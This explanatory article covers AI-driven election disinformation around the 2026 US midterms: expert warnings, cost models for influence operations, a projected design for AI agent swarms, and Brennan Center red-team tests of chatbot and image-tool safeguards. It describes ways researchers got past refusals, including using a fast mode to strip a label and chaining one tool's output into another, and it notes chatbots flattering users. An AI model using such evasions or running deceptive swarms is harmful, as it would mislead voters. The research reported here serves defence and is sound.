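# AI disinformation in the 2026 US midterm elections and the expert warnings about it

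## What did the experts warn of in October 2026?

In the weeks before the United States midterm elections on November 3, 2026, election researchers, members of Congress and cybersecurity specialists warned that artificial intelligence (AI) was making it easier to deceive voters. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term, and voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. The 2026 elections would decide which party controlled Congress for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency.

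Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads knowing it is false. The same material is misinformation when the person spreading it believes it, so a fake photograph can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when people who believe it share it. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images, audio or video from a written request. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Such operations long predate generative AI and do not require it.

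These categories only partly overlap. Election researchers got several chatbots to produce realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic reported in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Posting such a picture as evidence of fraud would be disinformation, but the picture is not a deepfake if the man in it does not exist. A campaign can also use generative AI openly in an advertisement without deceiving anyone.

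Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, as Javaid reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won a Senate seat.

### The warnings, from late summer to the eve of the vote

Much of the testing behind the warnings came from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Lawrence Norden, its vice president for elections and government, said in Hendrix's August interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that election officials increasingly faced threats of violence because of misinformation, including false conspiracy theories supported by AI.

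On September 18, Norden and David Evan Harris published *The Second AI Election* (2026), which The Fulcrum republished as *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The essay describes tests of six popular AI models and reports that users could easily get around their election safeguards, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI tool from producing harmful material. The title refers to the 2024 presidential election as the first AI election, though the essay opens by acknowledging that 2024 was only "supposed to be" the first.

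In October, attention turned to foreign governments. Citing people familiar with US intelligence, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia, Iran and China were all using AI in disinformation efforts ahead of the midterms. Foreign actors had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. Officials and researchers feared the same tactics would be used against the November vote, but Drozdiak wrote that it was not clear whether anyone was doing so yet.

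More specific reports followed within days. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, discussed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which links the video to Russia. On October 23, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes had told Politico that Russia had mounted an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Both sit on their chambers' intelligence committees, which gives them access to classified findings. As Democrats, they also have a stake in the outcome, because the deepfakes told people not to vote for their party.

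The Brennan Center reran its spring tests on six image generators. On October 22, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only one company showed real safety improvements. The next day, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that chatbots consistently pushed back when users put election conspiracy theories to them, a more favourable result that headlines about the tests tend to omit. However, most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

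The Guardian and CBS News were among the outlets that reported the warnings to general readers at the end of the month. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, published on October 29, is mainly about the danger that realistic scams pose to consumers. It also covers voters because the same technique can clone a candidate's voice or face as easily as a celebrity's.

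The most prominent expert was Frances Haugen. In 2021 she released tens of thousands of internal Facebook documents showing that the company knew its algorithms promoted political extremism, according to Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quoted Haugen on November 2, alongside Susan Hyde, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not say where or when Haugen had spoken. Its portrayal of American voters as overwhelmed by lies deserves more caution than the quotations in its article, because Drozdiak's sources counted China among the governments active online around the midterms.

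### Five claims that evidence can test

Taken together, the warnings come down to five claims:

1. The volume of AI-made election disinformation in 2026 was unprecedented.
2. Generative AI has made convincing disinformation cheap to produce.
3. Such posts get past content moderation, a platform's removal, labelling or down-ranking of posts that break its rules.
4. Platforms have cut back the protections they gave to earlier elections.
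5. Voters are coming to doubt genuine material as well as fake.

The first claim, that the volume of disinformation is unprecedented, has the weakest sourcing. Xinhua writes of AI-driven disinformation "flooding" voters' feeds, but it doesn't quote Haugen or Hyde calling the volume unprecedented. Haugen compares quality and price with the past, saying an operation can now have "quality that was impossible in 2016 for super, super cheap". When Ahmed and Doyle write "more willing than ever", they are describing how readily AI models make fake election images, not how many are in circulation.

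Two counts from October come closer to measuring the volume of AI disinformation, but neither measures it directly. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms by October 26, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard does not say that AI produced all of them, and the total cannot show a rise without a matching count from an earlier election. Xinhua cites figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The dollar value grew by a factor of more than 2,700, but these are paid campaign messages that contain AI-generated material, and many may deceive nobody, so the increase does not measure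 the growth of disinformation.

Haugen was describing current costs, and CBS News was also describing the present when it called deepfakes "a cinch" to create. At least one case of such tools in use was well documented. Earlier in October, Ahmed recounts, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. The case shows how such tools can help an operation, but not how much the operation cost or would have cost without them.

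Haugen said that people who spread disinformation can keep altering a post slightly to evade moderation, and "some of them are going to get through". Almost any filter can be evaded some of the time. The effect on an election would depend on the share of posts that get through and the number of people who then see them, and Haugen gave no figure for either.

The fourth claim is partly documented. By March 2026 Meta and X were labelling some AI-generated content but had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. In July the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) described a year of federal staff cuts and the dismantling of centres that tracked foreign disinformation. Experts who spoke to News From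 The States in 2025 had already expected the rollback of federal security programmes to make the midterms harder to defend. The cuts did take place, but the claim that they let more disinformation reach voters, or let it do more damage, was still a forecast in October.

The claim about doubt was almost entirely a forecast. On September 9, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would not only fall for fakes but also start to question what was real. A specialist in political campaign cybersecurity told CBS News, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." Hyde was concerned about whether people can make an informed choice once they no longer trust the information they receive.

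Two published figures do not establish that people doubt genuine recordings. Fewer than one person in ten can recognise an audio deepfake, according to a figure CBS News took from the security company Doppel. In an NPR, PBS and Marist poll reported by Gettysburg Connection, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content was likely to spread misleading information during the midterm season. Someone could miss fakes and expect to encounter them but still believe a genuine recording, so testing the claim requires having people judge real material.

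### The first "AI election"

Similar warnings had appeared in 2024. In February, Burke (2024) reported in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* that popular chatbots were giving out false and misleading information that threatened to disenfranchise voters. The headline described election officials and technology experts sounding the alarm on "the first AI election". In April, the Washington Post ran a headline saying that AI deepfakes threatened to upend elections worldwide and that no one could stop them. In May, Wentling (2024) published *Disinformation creates ‘precarious year for democracy,’ experts warn*. In August, Haugen made an argument close to the one she would make two years later, saying in Security Boulevard's *Facebook Whistleblower Fears Election Abuse* (2024) that AI "accelerates the ability to run really efficient influence operations".

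Fakes appeared in 2024. The Atlantic Council (2024) listed false images of Trump embracing the former health official Anthony Fauci, posing with Black supporters and under arrest. That September, the US Department of Justice announced that it had disrupted "Doppelganger", a Russian influence operation, and seized 32 of its web domains. The upheaval predicted in headlines did not follow. A retrospective in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asks how future elections can "similarly run without an AI-induced hitch". By October 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), the fear of AI manipulation in 2024 seemed "rather quaint", because the president himself was posting AI-generated pictures on official White House accounts, including one of himself as the pope, and secret manipulation no longer looked like the main concern.

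The sceptics have an argument beyond the one failed forecast. In both years, Haugen's argument was about what an operation can produce and at what cost. For an operation to harm an election, somebody must also choose to run it, enough voters must see what it produces, and some of them must believe it and act on it. Production could become almost free without changing these other steps much. If they were the hard ones, one would expect a quiet 2024.

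Lawfare's retrospective instead credits voluntary measures at the AI companies, and this explanation is the best reply the people issuing warnings have. Anthropic, for instance, put safety measures in place in advance, monitored how people were using its models, pointed users who asked about voting to reliable information, and published what had worked and what had not. Because the measures were voluntary, the retrospective tells election observers not to count on the same leaders, or the same measures, "in two years, four years, and beyond". Its evidence comes largely from the companies' own reports, which are good sources for what the companies did but not for what would have happened without the measures.

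The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2026. If precautions prevented trouble in 2024, then Ahmed and Doyle's finding that only one company had improved its image tools is serious, though their comparison runs from spring to October 2026 and does not show how the 2024 tools would have performed. If most voters never saw the fakes, or saw them and didn't care, weak safeguards matter much less.

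## How much cheaper has AI made an influence operation?

Frances Haugen, who worked at Google and then as a data engineer at Facebook, left Facebook in 2021 after it dissolved its civic integrity team, whose job included protecting elections from misinformation. In Security Boulevard in 2024, she warned mainly about volume and efficiency, saying that AI let people "amplify and multiply misinformation". Two years later, in Xinhua, she also commented on its quality, which she said would have been impossible in 2016.

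Neither article cites a price from her. The cost of written posts can be estimated, and AI saves a large share of it. The saving on a whole operation is smaller and much harder to estimate, because operators also pay for things other than writing.

### What Russia spent in 2016

The natural baseline is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. It employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. In 2014 the agency set up a "translator project" aimed at the United States, and by July 2016 more than 80 employees were working on it.

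The agency belonged to a wider effort called Project Lakhta. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the project's chief accountant draws on her books, which show that the project spent about 720 million rubles, or $12 million, in 2016. CyberScoop's *Indictments reveal how Russia’s 2016 election information warfare worked* gives a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million, somewhat above the average of about $1 million a month in those books. Project Lakhta also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and citizens of the European Union, so $12 million is an upper limit on what the American part cost that year.

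*The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, is the best source on the agency's output. It analyses data that the platforms gave to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The agency's 3,841 Twitter accounts posted about 10.4 million tweets, about 6 million of them original. The agency also put out about 116,000 Instagram posts, 61,500 Facebook posts and 1,100 YouTube videos. These totals cover 2014 to 2017, so they overstate what it produced in 2016 alone.

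### Which costs AI lowers

Writing and translation have become far cheaper. Musser notes in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) that copied text, stilted phrasing and idioms translated word for word have often exposed foreign operations. Language models rarely make those mistakes. An operator whose staff write poor English no longer has to choose between hiring better writers and relying on volume.

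Haugen's "impossible in 2016" is still too strong for text, because an operator could get good text then by paying skilled people to write it. DiResta and colleagues describe the agency's best Twitter personas as run by people who joined conversations as they happened and built relationships with real Americans, including journalists and influencers. Her phrase fits audio and video better. A graphics department could edit a photograph or cut together a clip, but it almost certainly could not make a convincing recording of a candidate saying something they had never said.

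AI also saves time on administrative work. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses.

A model can invent a biography and a face for a fake American, but the account also needs an internet connection that appears to be in the United States and sometimes a way to pay. Prosecutors alleged that the IRA rented servers in the United States to hide its location, and used stolen identities and fraudulent bank accounts. Generating text does not make any of these cheaper. Musser warns that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

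The Lakhta books include lines for distribution (getting posts in front of people), such as Facebook and Instagram advertisements, "bloggers", "activists" and the purchase of posts on social networks. AI does not lower the price of an advertisement, but the sums were small. In the first half of 2018 the project recorded a little over $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram and $18,000 for bloggers and "developing accounts" on Twitter, together less than 1% of a proposed budget of more than $10 million. If the agency won its audience mainly through the hours its staff spent building up pages and personas, then much of the cost of distribution was also labour.

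AI can make an influence operation either harder or easier to detect. It can word every post differently, which defeats filters that look for copies. But an operator who uses a commercial chatbot reveals its plans to the company that runs the chatbot, a risk that the IRA's human writers did not create.

### The price of a usable post

Musser, then a researcher at Georgetown University, modelled the choice facing an operator who already has accounts and wants to fill them. When people write everything, a post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. When a model drafts and a person checks, the cost is:

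**cost per usable post = (generation cost + reviewer's wage × review time) ÷ share of drafts that are usable**

The division at the end accounts for rejected drafts. If the reviewer rejects half of them, the operator pays for two drafts and two reviews to get one post.

If a writer earns $10 an hour and produces six posts in that time, each post costs $1.67. If a reviewer earning the same wage instead checks 60 AI drafts an hour and keeps half of them, each review costs $0.167. Generating a draft adds about $0.0024, which is what OpenAI charged in 2023 for 40 tokens (the fragments of words by which AI companies bill) from its strongest model. That brings the cost to $0.169 per draft. Because half the drafts are discarded, each usable post costs about $0.34, or 80% less than one written by a person. An operator who posts every draft unread pays only the $0.0024.

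The 80% depends heavily on the reviewer's speed. Sixty drafts an hour is ten times the writer's pace, the top of the range of two to ten times that Musser took from studies of programmers using AI. With the other assumptions unchanged, the cost of a usable post varies as follows:

| Drafts checked per hour | A quarter usable | Half usable | Three quarters usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (twice the writer's pace) | $3.34 | $1.67 | $1.11 |
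| 36 (six times) | $1.12 | $0.56 | $0.37 |
| 60 (ten times) | $0.68 | $0.34 | $0.23 |

The rule behind the table is that AI saves money when the gain in speed from reviewing drafts instead of writing them is greater than the number of drafts needed to find a good one. For example, a reviewer who works twice as fast as a writer but discards half the drafts saves nothing.

Musser estimated from job advertisements and press reports that actual Russian wages were below $10, at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. At five to 25 posts an hour, the average cost was $0.44 a post. Lower wages shrink the saving in dollars but hardly change it as a percentage, because the writer and the reviewer both earn less. Musser ran the model on 10,000 combinations of plausible values and found that AI became worthwhile, on average, once a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, a campaign of ten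 million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

These calculations use 2023 model prices, and prices for text of that quality have fallen since. The fall makes almost no difference to the cost of a reviewed post, because nearly all the money goes to the person reading the drafts. The $0.34 post would still cost $0.33 if generation were free, and $0.38 if generation cost ten times the 2023 price. Better models could have made a larger difference by 2026, because they leave the reviewer fewer drafts to reject.

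Monitoring by AI companies can reduce the saving. Musser assumed that each time a company catches an operator, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to regain access. On that assumption, the company would have to catch about one output in 25 before the operator returned to human writers. But if operators can download a slightly less reliable model and run it on their own machines, monitoring adds at most about $740,000, on average, to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

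Press reporting that Musser cites put the IRA's 2014 budget at about $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments that were probably salaries. If every employee had been a writer, which was far from true, and AI had cut the cost of their work by 80%, the agency's total spending would have fallen by 40%. That is a useful saving, but it would not have made the operation "super, super cheap", and the price of tweets was hardly holding back a government willing to spend $12 million a year. Cheap text matters more to people who could never have afforded an operation of that size.

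### Swarms: operations without the reviewer

The larger saving comes from removing the human reviewer. At 2023 prices, ten million unreviewed posts would cost $24,000 to generate, compared with roughly $3.4 million for ten million reviewed ones in the example above. In 2023 Musser thought that, except in campaigns meant only to distract, most operators would keep the reviewer because unreviewed posts would be too uneven in quality.

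By January 2026, a group of 22 researchers thought influence operations run by swarms of AI agents were near. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Science*, defines a swarm as a group of these agents that keeps persistent identities, coordinates, adapts as it goes, needs minimal human oversight and can work across several platforms.

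1. The operator gives each agent a persona and a memory. The agent keeps track of what it has said and to whom, so its profile still makes sense to someone who scrolls back through months of posts.
2. The agents map the network. They work out which communities exist, what the members believe and which topics are rising, then join the groups most open to the message and pick up their slang.
3. The operator sets an aim and the agents divide up the work. One person could direct thousands of personas. Each would use its own words and keep its own hours, and the agents would compare notes with a central program from time to time. Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, and these would not.
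4. The agents test their messages on live audiences. They post several versions, measure the response, spread the version that does best and begin again. The paper envisages millions of such small experiments.
5. The swarm stays. A human team winds down after an election, but agents can remain in a community for years and shift its conversation gradually.

Suppose someone wanted to spread a false story that a county had lost a box of ballots. One persona might mention a friend who worked at the count in a veterans' group. Another might ask in a parents' group whether anyone else had heard about it, and a third might say yes. Readers take agreement among strangers as evidence because they assume the strangers formed their views separately. Schroeder and colleagues call this false agreement a synthetic consensus and consider it a greater danger than any single false post.

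Many of the swarm's parts exist, but the complete swarm is a projection. The paper cites experiments in which people rated falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than those written by people. It describes the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond. A swarm could also cost more than the $24,000 figure suggests. An agent that reads a conversation, plans and revises might process a hundred times as much text as a bare post contains. At the 2023 price, that comes to $0.24 a post, or $2.4 million for ten million posts. With no reviewer to pay, the model would account for most of the cost, so the fall in model prices since 2023 would start to matter.

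The Science paper does not say when swarms might arrive. In *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’* (Booth, Schroeder and Kunst, 2026), a Guardian interview published the same day, the researchers said swarms could disrupt the 2028 presidential election at scale. The midterms were less than ten months away at the time, so an absence of swarms in 2026 would be only weak evidence against the warning.

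### The objection from scarce attention

All of these figures cover the cost of producing a post, but an operator wants people to read it. People already see far more posts than they can read, so a million more, even if they were free to produce, might not get the operator any more attention.

The IRA's record supports this objection. The counts by DiResta and colleagues work out to about 1,600 engagements (likes, shares, comments and the like) per Instagram post, 1,250 per Facebook post and 12 per original tweet. The agency posted by far the most on Twitter, where each post got the least response. Platforms count engagement differently, and DiResta and colleagues suspect that paid clicks may have inflated the Instagram total, but these problems are unlikely to account for a hundredfold gap. The tweets also reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 Twitter operation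 which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

The pattern persisted in 2026. In the Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in October, batches of AI-written comments drew few likes or replies, but some of the planted articles ran in outlets with real audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

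The counterargument is that AI agents make distribution cheaper too. In 2016 the IRA paid people to do the slow work of finding receptive communities, joining them, answering people and earning followers. A swarm of AI agents would do the same work for the price of computing. Senator Mark Warner similarly told Drozdiak that AI tools help foreign actors identify audiences as well as plan operations. Operators may also be able to bypass social media feeds. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) found that leaked files from a Russian agency under US sanctions set out plans for Wikipedia-style sites and phony think tanks that would supply search engines and chatbots with their facts. If the plan worked, chatbots would deliver the message to people looking for answers.

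## Do AI tools refuse to make false election material?

Most of the large AI companies have policies that prohibit election disinformation. If their tools reliably refused to make it, operators would have to go back to costlier human labour or run less capable models on their own machines. Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center tested how reliably the tools refused, and in August it published the results as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Chatbots consistently disputed false claims about elections, but every image, audio and video tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes.

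### Chatbots rejected the old conspiracy theories

Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, had feared that chatbots would become a new source of election misinformation. He told Hendrix that about half of Americans now use them, and that they tend to flatter users and adopt their views. The researchers therefore made the test hard by posing as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, drawing on the bios and social media feeds of election deniers. They presented six chatbots with familiar false claims, including rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens, and kept pushing when a chatbot disagreed.

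All six chatbots disputed every claim, but they were much less reliable on the details. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six had both. Ahmed, another of the researchers, gives an example from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea and explained the checks that make it implausible. But it also stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden said many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

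A separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, had similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that none of six models affirmed misleading claims in English more than 4% of the time. However, Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of these claims, and Google's Gemini to 18%. Every model did worse in Spanish, and four of the six gave inaccurate or incomplete answers to more than 40% of Spanish prompts.

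Factual errors matter more when someone asks where or when to vote, and the evidence on how often chatbots make them is mixed. States United, a nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers from users in six swing states, CyberScoop reported. In 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained verifiable errors, such as the wrong list of candidates. Follow-up tests in three of the states in 2026 found none. But McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the election, that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates. The follow-up covered only two products, so both findings can be right.

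The Brennan Center used old false claims that have been rebutted many times online. New ones are a harder problem because no rebuttals exist yet. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the fake video about James Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Norden had argued in August that election lies rarely change much, and that a new rumour about mail ballots will resemble those of 2020 and 2024. That is a good answer for rumours of fraud, but it doesn't help with an invented scandal about a particular candidate.

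### Every image, audio and video tool made convincing fakes

In the second part of the study, the researchers asked the chatbots how to make election content as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. They then asked for a hundred ready-made image prompts, to test whether one person could produce false evidence in bulk. Most of the chatbots refused, saying they would be helping to spread disinformation, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all hundred.

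The researchers then gave those requests to tools that make images, video and audio. The results included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Norden was surprised by how much the tools added without being asked, including government seals and the names or faces of real officials. The lettering in images now looked right, though he thought it might have given a fake away a couple of years earlier.

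Norden said that each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, so a persistent user will get a usable fake from any of them. The statement doesn't show how many attempts that would take, which determines the cost.

The safeguards failed in several ways, one of which was that the same product applied its rules unevenly. Many chatbots have a fast mode that answers almost at once and a slower mode that works through a request before responding. In the first round of tests, ChatGPT's slower mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label. The fast mode removed it on request, so the slower mode's stricter rules offered little protection.

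Other refusals were partial. A tool would produce most of a scene but quietly leave out the incriminating detail, which a second tool could then add. When the researchers asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then added the ballots. Neither company's safeguards had to handle the whole task, because Runway never drew the ballots and Gemini was editing an existing picture. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better than a compromise that anyone can reverse.

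Grok wrote the requested material, though it warned that some of it could lead to civil unrest. It told the researchers that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden guesses that Grok was relying on its standing instructions, which xAI publishes. They forbid help with things like building a nuclear bomb but do not mention election disinformation. In later runs, Grok no longer cited the list but still wrote the material.

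### What changed by October

When the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, only OpenAI had improved. Two other companies had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes.

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
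| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons, or refused |
| The others | Made convincing fakes | Changed little |

Ahmed and Doyle's headline, that major AI models are "more willing than ever" to create fake election images, overstates their results, since only two of the six tools got worse. The evidence is also stronger for Gemini than for Meta AI. Gemini's missing watermark is a change to the product, while Meta AI's lapse is a single request that it refused in April and granted in October. Image generators often respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so Meta may have loosened a rule, or the rule may never have worked consistently.

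The improvement at ChatGPT was deliberate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains in an October 20 update that ChatGPT now turns requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, into cartoon-like illustrations. The aim is to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. The change also closed the gap between ChatGPT's two modes. In October, the fast mode drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon, and the slower mode refused to make it.

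This design is sensible because a fake photograph of ballot stuffing is useful mainly as evidence, and a cartoon of the same scene can't serve that purpose. OpenAI describes the measure as applying to still images about interfering with elections or discouraging voters, so it doesn't cover most invented scandals about candidates, which other rules have to address.

It is unclear whether the study prompted the change. The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study, and Norden said a few days later that every company had been open to talking. OpenAI's update does not mention the Brennan Center.

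### The 41% figure from 2024

Researchers had found similar gaps before the previous election. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tested the image tools Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator with 40 text prompts. Its report, *Fake Image Factories*, says the tools created election disinformation in 41% of cases. All four produced misleading images despite leading AI companies' pledges ahead of that year's elections, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*.

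The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Midjourney did worst, producing false election images in 65% of tests, even though its guidelines banned attempts to influence an election. If each tool received each prompt once, Midjourney produced 26 images and the other three tools produced about 40 combined, or roughly a third of their attempts.

The 2024 figure of "41% of cases" is a share of attempts, while the 2026 finding of "every tool" is a count of products, so comparing them does not show that safeguards collapsed. All four tools tested in 2024 produced some misleading images, so the result by product was the same in both years. The two studies also used different prompts and mostly different tools.

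ChatGPT appears in both, and its willingness to make false election images has gone up and down, so a test result can go out of date within months. It was among the tools that made misleading images in March 2024. That August, Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus had refused outright to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box. By the spring of 2026 it was making realistic fakes again, at least occasionally, and by October it had switched to cartoons.

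These tests can show that a tool is able to make false election material and that its safeguards have a gap, but not how often people use the gap or how many voters see the results. The researchers write the requests themselves and do not release the results as propaganda. Counts of real requests are more informative. OpenAI reported that in the month before the 2024 election it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two major parties' presidential tickets (Greene et al., 2025). That shows heavy demand for such images and a safeguard that often worked. But the figure excludes requests that got through, and many of the rejected ones may have been jokes.

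### Chatbots could not recognise the fakes

In the last part of the study, the researchers gave the fake images back to the chatbots and asked whether they were real, as a voter might. Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at this. They often described AI-made images as genuine, including ones they had generated themselves. Some also falsely linked an image to an event or credited it to a real photographer.

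A chatbot does not normally keep a record of every image it makes, so when someone uploads one in a new conversation, it has to use the picture itself or marks in the file to judge where it came from. Judging from the picture has become very difficult. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes AI-generated images as all but impossible to tell from genuine ones.

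The marks that AI tools add to their output are known as provenance data, which records, visibly or invisibly, how a file was made. A visible watermark is a logo or label that an editor can crop or paint out. C2PA, an industry standard, stores a signed record of the image's origin in the file's metadata. The record can be detailed, but it may disappear when someone takes a screenshot. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the image itself. The signal can survive a screenshot but carries less information. OpenAI uses both C2PA and SynthID, although it warns in the guidance for its checking tool that a determined person can remove them.

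California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, requires companies to put such marks in the images their tools generate. The researchers then repeated the recognition test. In August, Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the only chatbot they had tested since the law took effect that read the metadata, and that its performance had improved. It also gave less confident answers than before, reporting whether it had found a mark and advising the user to check other sources. That is the right advice, because a picture without a mark can still be fake. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were still not looking for the marks by October.

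One problem is that the marks are not universal. According to Norden, the law lets each company use a mark that other companies' tools cannot read. OpenAI's public checking tool, for example, looks for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI's own products. Someone who doesn't know which tool made a picture may have to try several checkers, and none will find a mark if the picture came from a model that doesn't add one.

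This is also why the loss of Gemini's visible watermark matters, even though the invisible one remained. People scrolling through a feed can notice a visible mark, but an invisible one helps them only if they or the platform check for it.

AI companies have disputed other tests of this kind. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found that chatbots gave false accounts of AI-generated images. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for software developers, which does not reproduce ordinary use of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. These objections are reasonable. A link, for example, may not give the chatbot the original file or its metadata. The objection about links applies less to the Brennan Center, whose researchers gave the chatbots the fake material itself.

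### Company rules and election "war rooms"

The companies' written policies differed widely. When Bernard compared them in June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed plans for the midterms. OpenAI prohibited election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about where AI-made content came from. It also banned mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate and refused political advertisements. Anthropic had similar prohibitions and said it used automated classifiers and a threat intelligence team to enforce them. It had tested whether its models would run a deceptive campaign on their own. Anthropic does not offer models that generate images, video or audio, so the worst of the Brennan Center's findings don't apply to it.

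Google's election page covered deceptive content in search, in advertising and on YouTube, but Bernard found nothing on it about how the company would stop people from making such content with Gemini. Meta's plan covered labelling and removing material on its platforms, but not safeguards in Meta AI. xAI had no clear election policy.

Google and Meta, which wrote the least in their election plans about stopping the creation of fakes, were also the two companies whose tools got worse by October. Three or four companies are too few to establish that a specific policy makes the difference. OpenAI's prohibitions were already in force when ChatGPT's fast mode removed the label from the fake memo. ChatGPT improved because of a change to how the product responded.

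The companies faced less outside pressure than in 2024, when they signed a joint agreement at the Munich Security Conference promising to keep deceptive AI out of elections. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the website that had hosted the agreement, and he knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies were following it.

In the last week of the campaign, OpenAI opened an election "war room", a team monitoring events as they unfolded. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the team was meant to stop OpenAI's models from acting in a rogue way and people from using them in breach of the company's terms. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) gives its formal name as the Election Operations Center and adds that it was also meant to support voters. Chen Qinhan (2026) reported for the Chinese news site The Paper that Anthropic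 had set up a war room too, and that neither company had done so before.

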